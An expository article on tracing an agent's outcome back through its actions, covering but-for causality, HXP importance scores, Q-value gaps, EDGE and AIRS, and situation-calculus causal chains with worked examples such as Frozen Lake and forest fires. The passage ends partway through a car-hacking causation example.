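# Tracing an Outcome Back Through an Agent's Actions and States

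## What does it mean to trace an outcome back through an agent's trajectory?

Backward tracing explains how an agent that acts step by step reached a particular outcome. The search starts at the final state and looks for the most influential action shortly before it. The state in which the agent took that action becomes the next thing to explain, and the search repeats until it reaches the start of the episode or finds no more influential actions. The result is a short chain of actions, each of which helped create the situation in which the next one mattered. Researchers have developed versions for robots in small logical worlds, for programs that play games or steer drones and, most recently, for software agents built on language models.

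An agent here is anything that repeatedly faces a situation, called its state, and chooses what to do, called its action. One example comes from Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agent crosses a grid of ice cells towards a goal cell, and some of the cells are holes. Its state is its position, and its actions are left, down, right and up. The ice is slippery. In the version that Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023) used in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slides to each side with probability 0.2.

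Those numbers are the transition probabilities, written p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the current state and action, so the chance of a longer sequence is the product of the chances of its steps. On open ice, two attempts to go down both succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

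The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. One episode produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on up to the final state. The outcome to be explained is always a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "the agent has reached the goal" or "the agent is in a hole". It can be a success, a failure, or something the reward ignores, such as ending up in one corner of the map.

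People ask several different questions about such an agent, including why its policy chose a particular action in a particular state. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe many methods that identify which features of the state influenced the choice, for instance by highlighting regions of a game screen. Other methods construct a similar state in which the agent would have chosen differently, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reviews this approach. Neither kind of explanation depends on how the episode ended.

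Another question is what will probably happen next. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, answer it with three imagined continuations from the current state: the best case, the worst case and the most probable one.

Backward tracing means identifying which of the agent's past actions led to a recorded outcome, once the episode is over. Philosophers call this actual causality, as opposed to general causality. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, illustrate general causality with the question of whether smoking causes cancer. Actual causality concerns one sequence of events and what it led to. Walking along the edge of the lake may be a good habit overall and still cause the agent to drown in a particular episode.

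Few papers study this. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found only 13 that explain a particular sequence of interactions. Four of those identify the elements of the sequence that mattered most, and Saulières co-wrote two of the four.

Interest in tracing outcomes has grown with language-model agents, whose trajectories can run to hundreds of steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) observes that a single early decision may have doomed the whole run. The step where a problem appears doesn't reliably show where it began. *AgentTrace* (2026) gives a simple example in which a team of agents has to write a function that computes an average. At step 3, the coding agent adds a check for an empty list and types one equals sign where the programming language needs two. At step 4, a reviewing agent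 approves the code, and at step 5 the tests crash. A language model asked to identify the step that caused the failure chose step 5, but tracing back from the crash leads to step 3.

### The but-for test

The basic test for actual causes comes from law and philosophy: an action caused an outcome if, but for the action, the outcome would not have occurred. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an exact version for agents that act in sequence. A set of actions is a but-for cause of an outcome when

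- the agent took those actions and the outcome occurred,
- some different choice of those same actions would have prevented the outcome, and
- no smaller part of the set already meets these two conditions.

The last condition excludes irrelevant factors. Under these conditions, an outcome can have more than one cause. For example, if a missed alarm and a slow bus were both needed to make someone late, each is a but-for cause of the lateness.

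Suppose the agent on the lake has a hole to its left, chooses down, slides left and falls in. Choosing down passes the test because if the agent had chosen right, it could have moved right, up or down but not left, so it would not have fallen in on that step.

The comparison with up is harder because the transition probabilities don't determine whether the agent would have slid left again. Up and down both carry a 0.2 chance of a slide to the left. Suppose that each step draws a random number between 0 and 1, and that after down any number below 0.2 causes a slide to the left. If the same numbers also cause a slide to the left after up, the agent falls in either way. If they instead cause a slide to the right after up, and numbers from 0.2 to 0.4 cause the slide to the left, the agent survives by choosing up. Both arrangements reproduce the transition probabilities exactly.

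Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add a structural causal model, in which each next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise term. One can then rerun the episode with the same noise but one action changed. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because several such models can fit the same probabilities but give different results for what would have happened. The choice of model can therefore determine what counts as a cause.

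Sequences add a further complication, because an agent can act again after one of its actions is changed. In an example from the same paper, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and follows the policy of poisoning it unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If the first poisoning is undone, the assassin following this policy poisons the water at the second chance, and the victim still dies. The first poisoning alone therefore fails the test, but an odd pair passes it, namely poisoning at the first chance together with *not* poisoning at the second.

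This problem is called preemption. One event brings about the outcome and so prevents another event that would have done the same. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a well-known fix, which lets the person running the test hold some other actions at what they actually were. If the second action is held at "no poison", undoing the first saves the victim, so the first poisoning counts as a cause again. The plain but-for test is the special case in which nothing else is held fixed, as *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) states formally.

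The test can also count too many actions as causes. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot arm that is close to an object and moves away from it. Moving away counts as a cause of the object's current position because some other movement would have shifted the object. Every available action in that state is a cause by this test, so the test cannot be used to distinguish between them. An importance score compares the action taken with the average of its alternatives, so a single exceptional alternative has less weight. The scores can also be used to rank actions, which is necessary for a method that picks out one action per round.

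### A recipe with five choices

A test or score for single actions is not enough to make a trace. Anyone building one has to settle five things.

1. *How to describe the outcome.* "The agent is in a hole" and "the agent is in the hole in row 6" are different predicates, and they can have different causes.
2. *How to judge influence.* The options include a but-for test, a score, or the verdict of a language model that reads the log.
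3. *How far back each round looks.* Some methods consider the whole remaining past. Others search a window of a few steps, which saves computation and can miss a cause that lies further back.
4. *How to turn the state found into the next thing to explain.* Copying the state in full usually demands far too much, so the method has to work out which parts of it mattered.
5. *When to stop.* The beginning of the trajectory is one natural place, and the point where influence drops to zero is another.

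The choice of where to stop matters because almost every step depends on something earlier. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the faulty step in failed language-model runs, gives an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another misuses it in a comparison at step 16, and step 19 outputs the wrong count as a result. *DeFA* identifies step 16 as the faulty step, which matches the human annotation. A method that always traced the chain back to its start would have picked the retrieval at step 12.

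### Bob's day

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) introduces B-HXP, its version of the recipe, with the example of a man named Bob at the end of his day. Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. Five yes-or-no features describe his state: whether he is hungry, happy and tired, whether his fridge is full, and whether his car has a full tank. At the end of the day he is happy, tired and not hungry, and neither the fridge nor the tank is full. Nothing in Bob's world is random. The predicate is "Bob is not hungry".

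With a window of four actions, the first round covers nap, eat, water the plants and read. Eating has the highest importance score, which the paper sets at 0.5 for illustration. Just before the meal, Bob was hungry, neither happy nor tired, and had a full fridge and a car with a less than full tank. Happiness, tiredness and fuel don't affect whether he can eat, so those three of the five features drop out. From any state in which he is hungry and the fridge is full, Bob is at least as likely to end up not hungry as he was from this one. "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge" becomes the intermediate predicate, the new statement to explain.

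The second round covers the four actions before the meal: work, shop, watch TV and nap. The nap is included again because the new window starts from the meal. Shopping ranks highest. Every action has now been considered at least once, so the search stops. The resulting explanation is that Bob is not hungry because he shopped and then ate.

Both actions also pass the but-for test, assuming that the fridge was not full before he went shopping and that he had nothing else to eat. He would have stayed hungry without the meal, which he could not have had without the shopping. Liu and Belle build this dependence of later actions on earlier ones into their own test. When they remove the opening part of a recorded sequence, they also remove any later action that has become impossible as a result, such as a robot dropping an object it never picked up.

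Testing shopping directly against the final state would therefore have found it too. The chain adds the link between the two actions, the full fridge, which explains why shopping several steps earlier affected Bob's hunger.

The result depends heavily on the choices, even in this small example. No feature of the state records money, so the trace can't show whether Bob's work paid for the groceries. With a window of two, the first round would have covered only watering the plants and reading, so one of those would have been picked as the important action. Saulières and colleagues suggest reading intermediate predicates as subgoals, but half of this one is being hungry, which is unlikely to have been Bob's goal. The predicate describes the state he was in when he took the important action.

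Three lines of work trace outcomes back in different ways. Logical theories of action assume exact rules for what each action does and use regression to compute what must have been true before an action for the outcome to hold after it. *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2018) is a leading example. Explainable reinforcement learning, which includes B-HXP, allows for chance and works with probabilities and short windows of the trajectory. People who debug language-model agents usually have no such rules or probabilities, only a log of messages and tool calls. They look for the decisive step, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Methods such as *FALAT* (2026) search for this step by following the dependencies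 between steps.

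## How is the influence of a single action measured?

The importance score of 0.5 for eating in the example of Bob's day was made up for illustration. Real scores come from a calculation called History eXplanation based on Predicates (HXP), which Saulières and colleagues published in 2023. HXP scores every action in one recorded trajectory for one predicate. The backward version, B-HXP, uses the same kind of score in each round.

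The calculation begins in one state s of the trajectory. Suppose the agent takes action a there and then follows its policy until k steps have passed. The number k is the horizon. On slippery ice the agent could end up in many different states. HXP lists the states that a can lead to, with their probabilities. For each of them it looks up the action the policy would take, lists the states that this action can lead to, and multiplies the probabilities along the way. After k steps there is a list of possible end states, and the utility of a is the total probability of those in which the predicate d is true:

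u(s, a) = Σ P(end state | s, a, policy), summed over the end states in which d is true

The importance score compares this with what the agent's other options offered:

imp(s, a) = u(s, a) − average of u(s, a′) over the other available actions a′

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the predicate is certain to hold after a and cannot hold after any other action. A score of −1 means the reverse.

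Suppose an agent on the frozen lake has a hole to its left, the predicate is "the agent is in a hole" and the horizon is one step. Going left has utility 0.6. Going up or down has utility 0.2, because the agent may slide left, and going right has utility 0. The score of going left is its utility minus the average utility of the other three actions, which is 0.6 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.467.

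Longer horizons work the same way, but the number of possible futures grows quickly with k. The method also requires known transition probabilities. *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account of HXP by Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, states this limit. The policy must be available too, because the calculation includes states that the agent never reached in the recorded episode. It must also be deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same state.

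### Compared with what?

Suppose an agent chooses an action with utility 0.7 over two others with utilities 0.4 and 0.1. The alternatives average 0.25, so the HXP score is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. Comparing the chosen action with the best alternative instead gives 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Another measure subtracts the worst utility in the state from the best, which gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The measures differ more when the agent chooses badly:

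| Measure | Agent chose the 0.7 action | Agent chose the 0.4 action | Agent chose the 0.1 action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen minus average of the others (HXP) | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Chosen minus best alternative | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Best minus worst | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best-minus-worst gap is the same in all three columns because it describes the state. It shows that the choice of action mattered, but not whether the action the agent took made the outcome more or less likely.

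The average in the HXP score is the chance of the outcome if the agent had picked one of its other actions at random. This comparison is slightly odd, since a trained agent is unlikely to choose at random. If the outcome is a success and the question is whether this action was needed for it, the natural comparison is with the best alternative, which gives an influence of 0.3. If the outcome is a failure and the question is whether the agent could have avoided it, the comparison should be with the safest alternative, which has utility 0.1 and gives an influence of 0.6. Using the average gives a value between these two.

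The score can also be 0 when the choice of action matters, as in the middle column, where switching to another action would have moved the probability by 0.3 in one direction or the other. And the score depends on how many poor options are available. In Connect Four, where a player drops a token into one of seven columns, suppose that two columns each lead to a win with probability 0.9 and the other five never do. Choosing one of the two good columns scores 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, even though the player could have done as well with the other good column.

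### A slip on the ice

In most of the paper's own examples, the scores agree with what a person would pick out. In one, four drones should each end up in a different quarter of the map, but the blue drone starts in the same quarter as the green one. The blue drone's first action scores 0.819, and its next four score at most 0.025 because by then it is alone in its quarter. In a lost game of Connect Four, the player's first three moves score −0.053, −0.082 and −0.046, and the last two, which gave the opponent an opening to win, score 0.234 and 0.256.

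In the Frozen Lake example, the predicate is "the agent is in a hole". The trajectory's five actions, numbered 0 to 4, have exact scores of −0.323, 0.315, −0.262, −0.294 and −0.119. Only action 1 made a fall more likely than the average alternative would have. The agent stood beside the hole at coordinates (6,3) and chose left, which gave it at least a 0.6 chance of falling in. But it slipped on the ice and missed that hole.

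Since left had a utility of at least 0.6 and a score of 0.315, the other three actions must have averaged at least 0.285. The agent was in some danger whatever it did. Still, the action ranked most important for falling into a hole is one after which the agent escaped that hole. The paper's text doesn't specify how the episode ended. If the agent never fell, left was ranked most important for an outcome that didn't happen. If the agent later fell into a different hole, at least 0.6 of the utility of left still came from the hole it had escaped.

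So the score measures how far an action raises the probability of an outcome compared with the alternatives, not whether the action brought the outcome about in this particular episode. An action can also have a negative score even though it brought the outcome about. In the earlier example, the agent chose down beside a hole on its left, slid left and fell in, and choosing down passed the but-for test. With a horizon of one step, down has utility 0.2, and its alternatives have 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which average about 0.267. The score of down is therefore about −0.067, which means that down made the fall slightly less likely than the alternatives would have on average.

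HXP averages over all the ways the agent might have slipped on the ice and ignores how it actually slipped. A score for causes would have to keep the actual slip. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) keeps the actual noise, but uses it to explain why a policy chose a certain action, such as the amount of water for a field. The method works out the noise from what happened, changes one input, and recomputes the result with the same noise. This relies on the assumption that the noise is simply added to the value predicted by a learned function. If the function predicts 10 litres and the agent used 12, the noise is 2 litres and stays at 2 when the humidity changes.

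This assumption gives a single answer where the transition probabilities alone allow several, but it doesn't suit the ice, which would need a different model of the noise. An agent that tries to go left but slides up lands one cell to the right and one cell up from where it intended. Adding the same shift to an attempted move right would put the agent two cells to the right and one up from where it started, which the rules of the lake don't allow.

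HXP avoids all of this by using only probabilities, which is better for some purposes. Going left beside a hole was risky even though the agent didn't fall in, and someone who wants to improve the policy should know that. Explaining why this episode ended as it did requires a further check.

### A horizon that doesn't move

By default, HXP sets k to the length of the whole trajectory, regardless of where the action occurs in it. Saulières and colleagues chose a long horizon because an action's effect may take time to appear. In the drone example about a good position away from the others, the yellow drone's first action gets a score of −0.339 because it brings the drone closer to the red one. Its second action gets 0.475 because the drone begins to move away.

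Because the horizon is fixed, the scores of later actions depend on states beyond the end of the recorded trajectory. In a trajectory of five actions, each score depends on the state five steps later, counting the action itself as the first step. The first action's score therefore depends on the state where the trajectory ended, while the last action's score depends on a state four steps after the recording stopped. The −0.119 for the last action on the lake concerns such an unobserved state.

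In an artificial example, an agent walks along a corridor with no randomness. At each step it can move right or stay, and its policy is always to move right. It starts in cell 0, makes five moves and is in cell 5 when the recording ends. The predicate is "the agent is in cell 5". All five moves were equally necessary, since staying put at any one step would have left the agent in cell 4.

With the fixed horizon, the first move scores 1 because moving right leads to cell 5 after five steps, while staying once leads to cell 4. The second move starts in cell 1 and scores −1, because moving right leads to cell 6 after five steps, while staying once leads to cell 5. From cell 2 onwards, the agent overshoots cell 5 either way, so the last three moves score 0. The scores differ even though each move took the agent one cell to the right.

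Checking the predicate at the real end of the trajectory would fix this. The horizon would then be five steps for the first action, four for the second and so on down to one for the last, and every move in the corridor would score 1. However, the scores within a trajectory would be based on futures of different lengths.

How serious the problem is depends on the outcome. A lost game stays lost, so the extra steps cannot undo it, but they do give other actions more time to lead to the same loss. If an agent is almost sure to fall into a hole within fifty steps whatever it does, every utility at that horizon is close to 1 and every score is close to 0. If the outcome is being in a certain cell or region, the agent can leave after a few steps, and a fixed horizon can then change the ranking altogether, as it does in the corridor.

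### The Q-value gap

An older way to find important moments uses the agent's Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many agents learn these values during training, so they are often available at no extra cost. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

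I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a

Their algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of states with the largest gaps. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), a new state replaces the least important one in the collection if it is more important, and each state is shown in a short clip with the steps around it. People who saw these clips judged agents' abilities better than people who saw baseline summaries. The clips are meant to show what an agent is like in general, so a state can be important in this sense but unrelated to how a given episode ended.

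Several variants compare actions differently. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) looks for states in which a few actions have high values and most are mediocre or poor. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) expresses this as the best value minus the average value of all actions. For three actions with values 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the gap and the difference from the average are both 0.3. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures how much the choice of an action reduces the variance of the total reward, and treats the top tenth of states as critical.

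*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports large best-minus-worst gaps in Pacman when Pacman is right beside the food or fairly close to a ghost it is hunting. A single step decides a lot in these situations. Beside the food, for example, Pacman either eats the pill or walks away from it. But the moves that brought Pacman to the food can matter just as much for the final result, and an explanation that includes only the largest gaps can leave them out.

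Q-values and HXP utilities are closely related on the frozen lake, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. If later rewards count in full, Q(s, a) is the probability of ever reaching the goal, which is the utility for the predicate "the agent has reached the goal" with an unlimited horizon. The two differ for the other predicates, because the reward limits which outcomes a Q-value can explain. For example, falling into a hole and wandering until time runs out both earn 0, so a Q-value cannot distinguish them.

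The size of the gap has no fixed meaning either. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, doubling every reward doubles every gap without changing the agent's behaviour. By contrast, an HXP score of 0.4 always means a difference of 40 percentage points in the chance of the outcome.

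### Learning which steps go with the final reward

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) can be used when transition probabilities and Q-values are unavailable, because it needs only the states, actions and rewards from recorded episodes. It trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its steps. The model's last stage is a weighted sum with one weight per time step, and steps with large weights count as important. An earlier stage, a Gaussian process, captures which steps and which episodes resemble each other.

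In the main version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so they describe which time steps tend to matter for this agent. To explain a single episode, EDGE identifies the steps in it that correlate strongly with the generally important ones.

A model can predict well from steps that had no influence on the result, so the weights need to be tested. Guo and colleagues took 2,000 episodes that the agent had won, found the 30 time steps that were most often important, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in new games. Its win rate fell in the video game Pong and in two simulated contests between robots, which shows that those steps influence the result. In Pong, it fell by about 65 points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps picked by four other methods. The margin was much smaller in the robot contests, where it fell by 35 and 43 points, compared with 34 and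 41 for the best other method.

The steps with the largest weights may still be the wrong place to look for the origin of a failure. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent was out of position. If so, the mistake lies in the earlier moves that left it there. The loss becomes visible only at the miss, so a model that predicts the reward can be expected to give the miss a large weight.

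Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, adapt the idea to single episodes. Their model predicts the final reward r as

r = Σ θ(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) + b

where xᵢ is a summary of the states up to step i, and θ and g are neural networks. The weight θ(xᵢ) now depends on the episode. Its absolute value is the importance of step i, after a filter has removed steps whose states hardly correlate with the reward. Dropping the sign loses information, and one of the paper's own experiments shows how much. The agent in it was a dishonest cryptocurrency miner deciding when to reveal the blocks it had found. For each of the five states that AIRS selected most often, the researchers replaced the agent's usual action with a random different one. The average reward rose in two cases, by 0.187 and 0.271, and fell in the other three, by as much as 0.443. All five states were "important", but in three of them the agent had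 been doing the right thing.

To compare methods, Yu and colleagues replaced the action at the step each method selected with a random one. They measured how much the reward changed, relative to the change after doing the same at a randomly selected step. AIRS had the highest ratio in all their applications, which included driving, malware and attacks on computer networks. They attribute its advantage over HIGHLIGHTS to the latter's use of Q-values, which are expectations over many possible runs, while the task is to explain one. The same objection applies to HXP, which also averages over futures that didn't occur. However, AIRS had an advantage only when few actions were changed. When the researchers randomised six steps in the mining task or 30% of the steps in driving, every method did worse than random selection.

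One case from the network attacks comes close to a but-for test. The agent kept attacking computers it already controlled and never took over the whole network. AIRS identified one step in the middle of the run. The researchers replayed the episode up to that step, replaced a single action with a random one and let the policy continue, and the agent took over the entire network. They traced the behaviour to two likely bugs in the reward and reported them to Microsoft, which had built the simulator and acknowledged the findings. The evidence that the action mattered in that episode came from the replay, since the researchers used the score only to decide where to look.

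*StateMask* (2023) trains a second network to decide when the agent's actions can be replaced with random ones without hurting its performance. The critical steps are those where the agent has to choose its own action.

### Ranking whole trajectories

The Q-value gap can also be used to score whole trajectories. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, December 2025) multiplies the best-minus-worst gap in each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then averages the products over the trajectory. Closeness to the goal is the value of the current state divided by the value of the final one. The paper uses these scores to find the best runs in a mixed collection gathered during training.

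The extra factor made a large difference in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. With it, the five highest-scoring trajectories had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The five chosen by the gap alone had an average reward of 117 and reached the 1,000-step limit. The difference was slight in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height: 68.8 steps with the factor and 70 without it.

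Average importance is a poor way to find the one step that decided an episode. A 100-step trajectory with one step of importance 50 and 99 of importance 0 averages 0.5, so it ranks below a trajectory in which every step has importance 0.6. After ranking the trajectories, Clifford and colleagues go through the top one state by state, each time forbidding the action the agent took and letting the policy continue from there. In Acrobot, every alternative took longer than the original. This supports the claim that the agent chose a good path, but it doesn't identify a step that made the path good.

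The methods differ most in what they require and in which outcomes they can handle:

| Method | What it needs | Outcome it can explain | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HXP | Transition probabilities, a deterministic policy and one trajectory | Any predicate | A signed score for each action |
| Q-value gap | Q-values | Expected reward | An unsigned score for each state |
| EDGE | Many episodes with their final rewards | Final reward | Weights for time steps, mostly shared by all episodes |
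| AIRS | Many episodes with their final rewards | Final reward of one episode | An unsigned score for each step |
| *Know your Trajectory* | State values, Q-values and a collection of trajectories | Reward | One score for each trajectory |

None of these numbers is a share of the outcome. The five scores on the frozen lake add up to −0.683, but that sum has no meaning. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, are instead designed to add up to a fixed total.

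For backward tracing, the third column matters most. After its first round, the search has to explain a predicate such as "Bob is hungry and has a full fridge", to which no designer attached a reward. HXP can immediately score the earlier actions against this new predicate, using the same policy and transition probabilities. An approach based on Q-values would first have to learn new values, with a reward for reaching such a state. EDGE and AIRS would need to train a new model on episodes relabelled by whether Bob was hungry with a full fridge, including enough episodes in which he was.

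## How can causes be chained backward when the rules of the environment are exact?

HXP needs probabilities because an action on slippery ice can have several results. If every action has exactly one result, a tracer doesn't need scores and can look for the step at which the outcome changed from false to true and then stayed true. Batusov and Soutchanski based their definition of a cause on this idea and wrote it in the situation calculus, a logic of actions and change that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed in 1969.

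### Using the rules in reverse

In this logic, a situation is a history of actions. The initial situation contains no actions, and each new action makes the history one step longer. A description of an environment consists mainly of

- the facts that hold in the initial situation,
- a precondition for each action, which specifies exactly when the action is possible, and
- a rule for each changeable fact, which specifies exactly when the fact holds after an action.

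The rules for changeable facts, known as successor state axioms, all have the same form. A fact holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it already held and the action does not make it false. For the fridge in the example of Bob's day, the rule might be

full after a ⟺ a is shopping, or (full before a, and a is not eating)

Raymond Reiter, who gave the rules this form, assumed that they cover every way a fact can change. Under this assumption, only shopping can fill Bob's fridge and only eating can empty it.

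Regression takes a statement about the situation after an action and replaces each fact in it with the right-hand side of that fact's rule. The resulting statement is true before the action exactly when the original is true afterwards. For example, regressing "the fridge is full" through watching TV leaves the statement unchanged. Regressing it through shopping gives "true", because the fridge is always full after shopping.

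The technique is older than its use for finding causes. In the 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a program instruction, which is the least that must be true before the instruction runs for a given statement to be true afterward. If a program adds 1 to x and x must then be greater than 5, x has to be greater than 4 beforehand. Richard Waldinger introduced goal regression to artificial intelligence in 1975, and planning programs use it to work back from a goal to conditions that already hold. *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality* (Batusov and Soutchanski, 2019) traces the idea to the chemist Elias James Corey, who in the 1960s planned how to make a molecule by starting from the finished product. In the 1980s, programs using explanation-based learning worked out why the solution to one problem succeeded, then regressed the goal through that explanation to find other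 cases in which the solution would succeed.

### The achievement causal chain

A planner has to choose its actions, while a tracer already has them on record. Batusov and Soutchanski's procedure goes through the record as follows:

1. Find the action that made the effect true for good. The effect must be false just before this action and true from then until the end of the history. This action is the primary cause.
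2. Regress the effect through the primary cause and add the action's precondition. The result describes what had to hold beforehand for the action to be possible and to work.
3. Take this description as the new effect, cut the history off just before the primary cause, and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the new effect has been true since the initial situation.

The actions found in this way form the achievement causal chain. Each round has at most one primary cause, so no ranking is needed. Each round also searches the whole remaining history, not just a window of it. If the original effect was true from the start, the history contains no cause for it.

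Suppose that Bob can eat whenever his fridge is full and that eating always ends his hunger. Regression traces the effect "Bob is not hungry" back to eating. Eating requires a full fridge, so the next effect to explain is "the fridge is full", which regression traces back to shopping. B-HXP found the same two actions, but its intermediate predicate also included Bob's hunger. Regression leaves hunger out because the rules don't require Bob to be hungry to eat.

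### Two forest fires

The standard test case for theories of causation is a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and the forest burns. In one version the fire needs both the match and the lightning, and in the other either one alone is enough.

The history has three actions, drop, strike and ignite, in that order. Ignition is an event in nature, but the theory treats it like any other action. Dropping a match and striking are always possible. The rules are simple because nothing in this example ever becomes false again:

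- Match after a ⟺ a is drop, or Match before a
- Lightning after a ⟺ a is strike, or Lightning before a
- Fire after a ⟺ a is ignite, or Fire before a

The two versions differ only in the precondition for ignite. If the fire needs both, the precondition is "Match and Lightning".

The effect "Fire" became true with ignite. Regressing it through ignite gives "ignite is ignite, or Fire", which is always true, so only ignite's precondition, "Match and Lightning", remains to be explained. That precondition became true with strike. Regressing it through strike gives "(strike is drop, or Match) and (strike is strike, or Lightning)", which reduces to "Match" because strike is not drop and the second bracket is always true. "Match" became true with drop, and regressing it through drop leaves nothing to explain. The chain is drop, strike, ignite. If the lightning had come before the match, the chain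 would contain the same three actions.

If either the match or the lightning is enough for ignition, the precondition for ignite is "Match or Lightning". Drop made this condition true, and it stayed true after strike, so drop is its primary cause. Regressing the condition through drop gives "true", so the search ends and the causal chain is drop, ignite. If the lightning had come first, the chain would be strike, ignite.

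Blaming only the match is plainly right under Reiter's rule that natural events happen as soon as they are possible, which Batusov and Soutchanski also adopt. Under that rule, the fire would start right after the match fell, and the lightning would strike a forest that was already burning. The chain would still be drop, ignite. But the example puts both the match and the lightning before the fire. If the fire really did start only after both, blaming only the match may seem arbitrary and is harder to defend.

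### Preemption and the Halpern-Pearl definition

This last version is a case of preemption, since the lightning would have started the fire if the match had not. Such cases need no special treatment because the procedure does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. In another of the paper's examples, an assassin poisons a cup of coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. A backup would have poisoned the coffee if the assassin had not. Drinking made "the victim is dead" permanently true, and it required poisoned coffee, which the assassin had supplied. The chain therefore includes the drinking and the assassin's poisoning, but not the backup, who never acted.

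Halpern and Pearl's approach considers what would have happened otherwise. They describe a case with variables and equations, such as "fire = match or lightning". Their most recent version, known as the modified definition, extends the but-for test by letting one hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected causes.

When a fire needs both a match and lightning, removing either one prevents it, so each is a cause by itself. When either is enough, the lightning still starts the fire if only the match is removed. Preventing the fire requires removing both, so the cause is the match and the lightning together, and each is only part of a cause.

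The definitions can also disagree about a switch on a railway line. An engineer flips the switch, which sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. The chain for the train's arrival goes back through the second junction to the first. Passing the first junction put the train on one of the two tracks. Regressing "the train is on the left or the right track" through that step gives "the switch is set to the left, or it is not", which is always true, so the flip is not a cause.

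Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, whether flipping the switch causes the train's arrival depends on the choice of variables. If a single variable represents the track taken, and the train arrives by either track, no change to the switch can prevent the arrival, so the flip is not a cause. If "on the left track" and "on the right track" are separate yes-or-no variables, one can undo the flip while holding "on the right track" at its actual value, no. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause. Batusov and Soutchanski use these separate variables and report that the modified definition does not count the flip as a cause, but under the conditions they state, it does.

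| Case | Achievement causal chain | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire needs match and lightning | Contains both | Each is a cause |
| Either is enough, match first | Contains the match only | The two together are the cause |
| Assassin with a backup | Contains the poisoning | The poisoning is a cause |
| Railway switch | Does not contain the flip | Depends on the variables |

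Much of the disagreement about the fire comes from the order of events, which the equations leave out. Batusov and Soutchanski prove this by translating any Halpern-Pearl model into the situation calculus. In the translation, each action computes one variable's value from values already known, and several orders are usually possible. A fact is a cause by itself under the modified definition exactly when its action is in the chain for every possible order, and it is part of a cause exactly when its action is in the chain for at least one. When either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire, there are four possible orders, because the fire can be computed as soon as one of the two is known. The match is in the chain in two of them and the lightning in the other two, so each is part of a cause and neither is a cause by itself.

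The order of events in a recorded trajectory is known, so a definition of cause that uses this order gives a more specific answer. If the record doesn't show which of two events came first, naming them together is safer.

### Does the chain contain every action that mattered?

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (2020), Khan and Soutchanski compare the chain with a version of the but-for test. They remove one action from the history, along with every later action this makes impossible, and check whether the effect still holds at the end.

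Their example is a car that two hackers are trying to control. One hacker waits at an intersection and can take over any car there by intercepting the signal of its key. The other works remotely and can take over any car that lacks the latest security patch. The history has seven actions:

1. The remote hacker takes over the car.
2. The car is recovered.
3. The patch goes in.
4. The car drives to the intersection.
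5. The hacker there takes it over.
6. The patch is erased.
7. The remote hacker attacks again.

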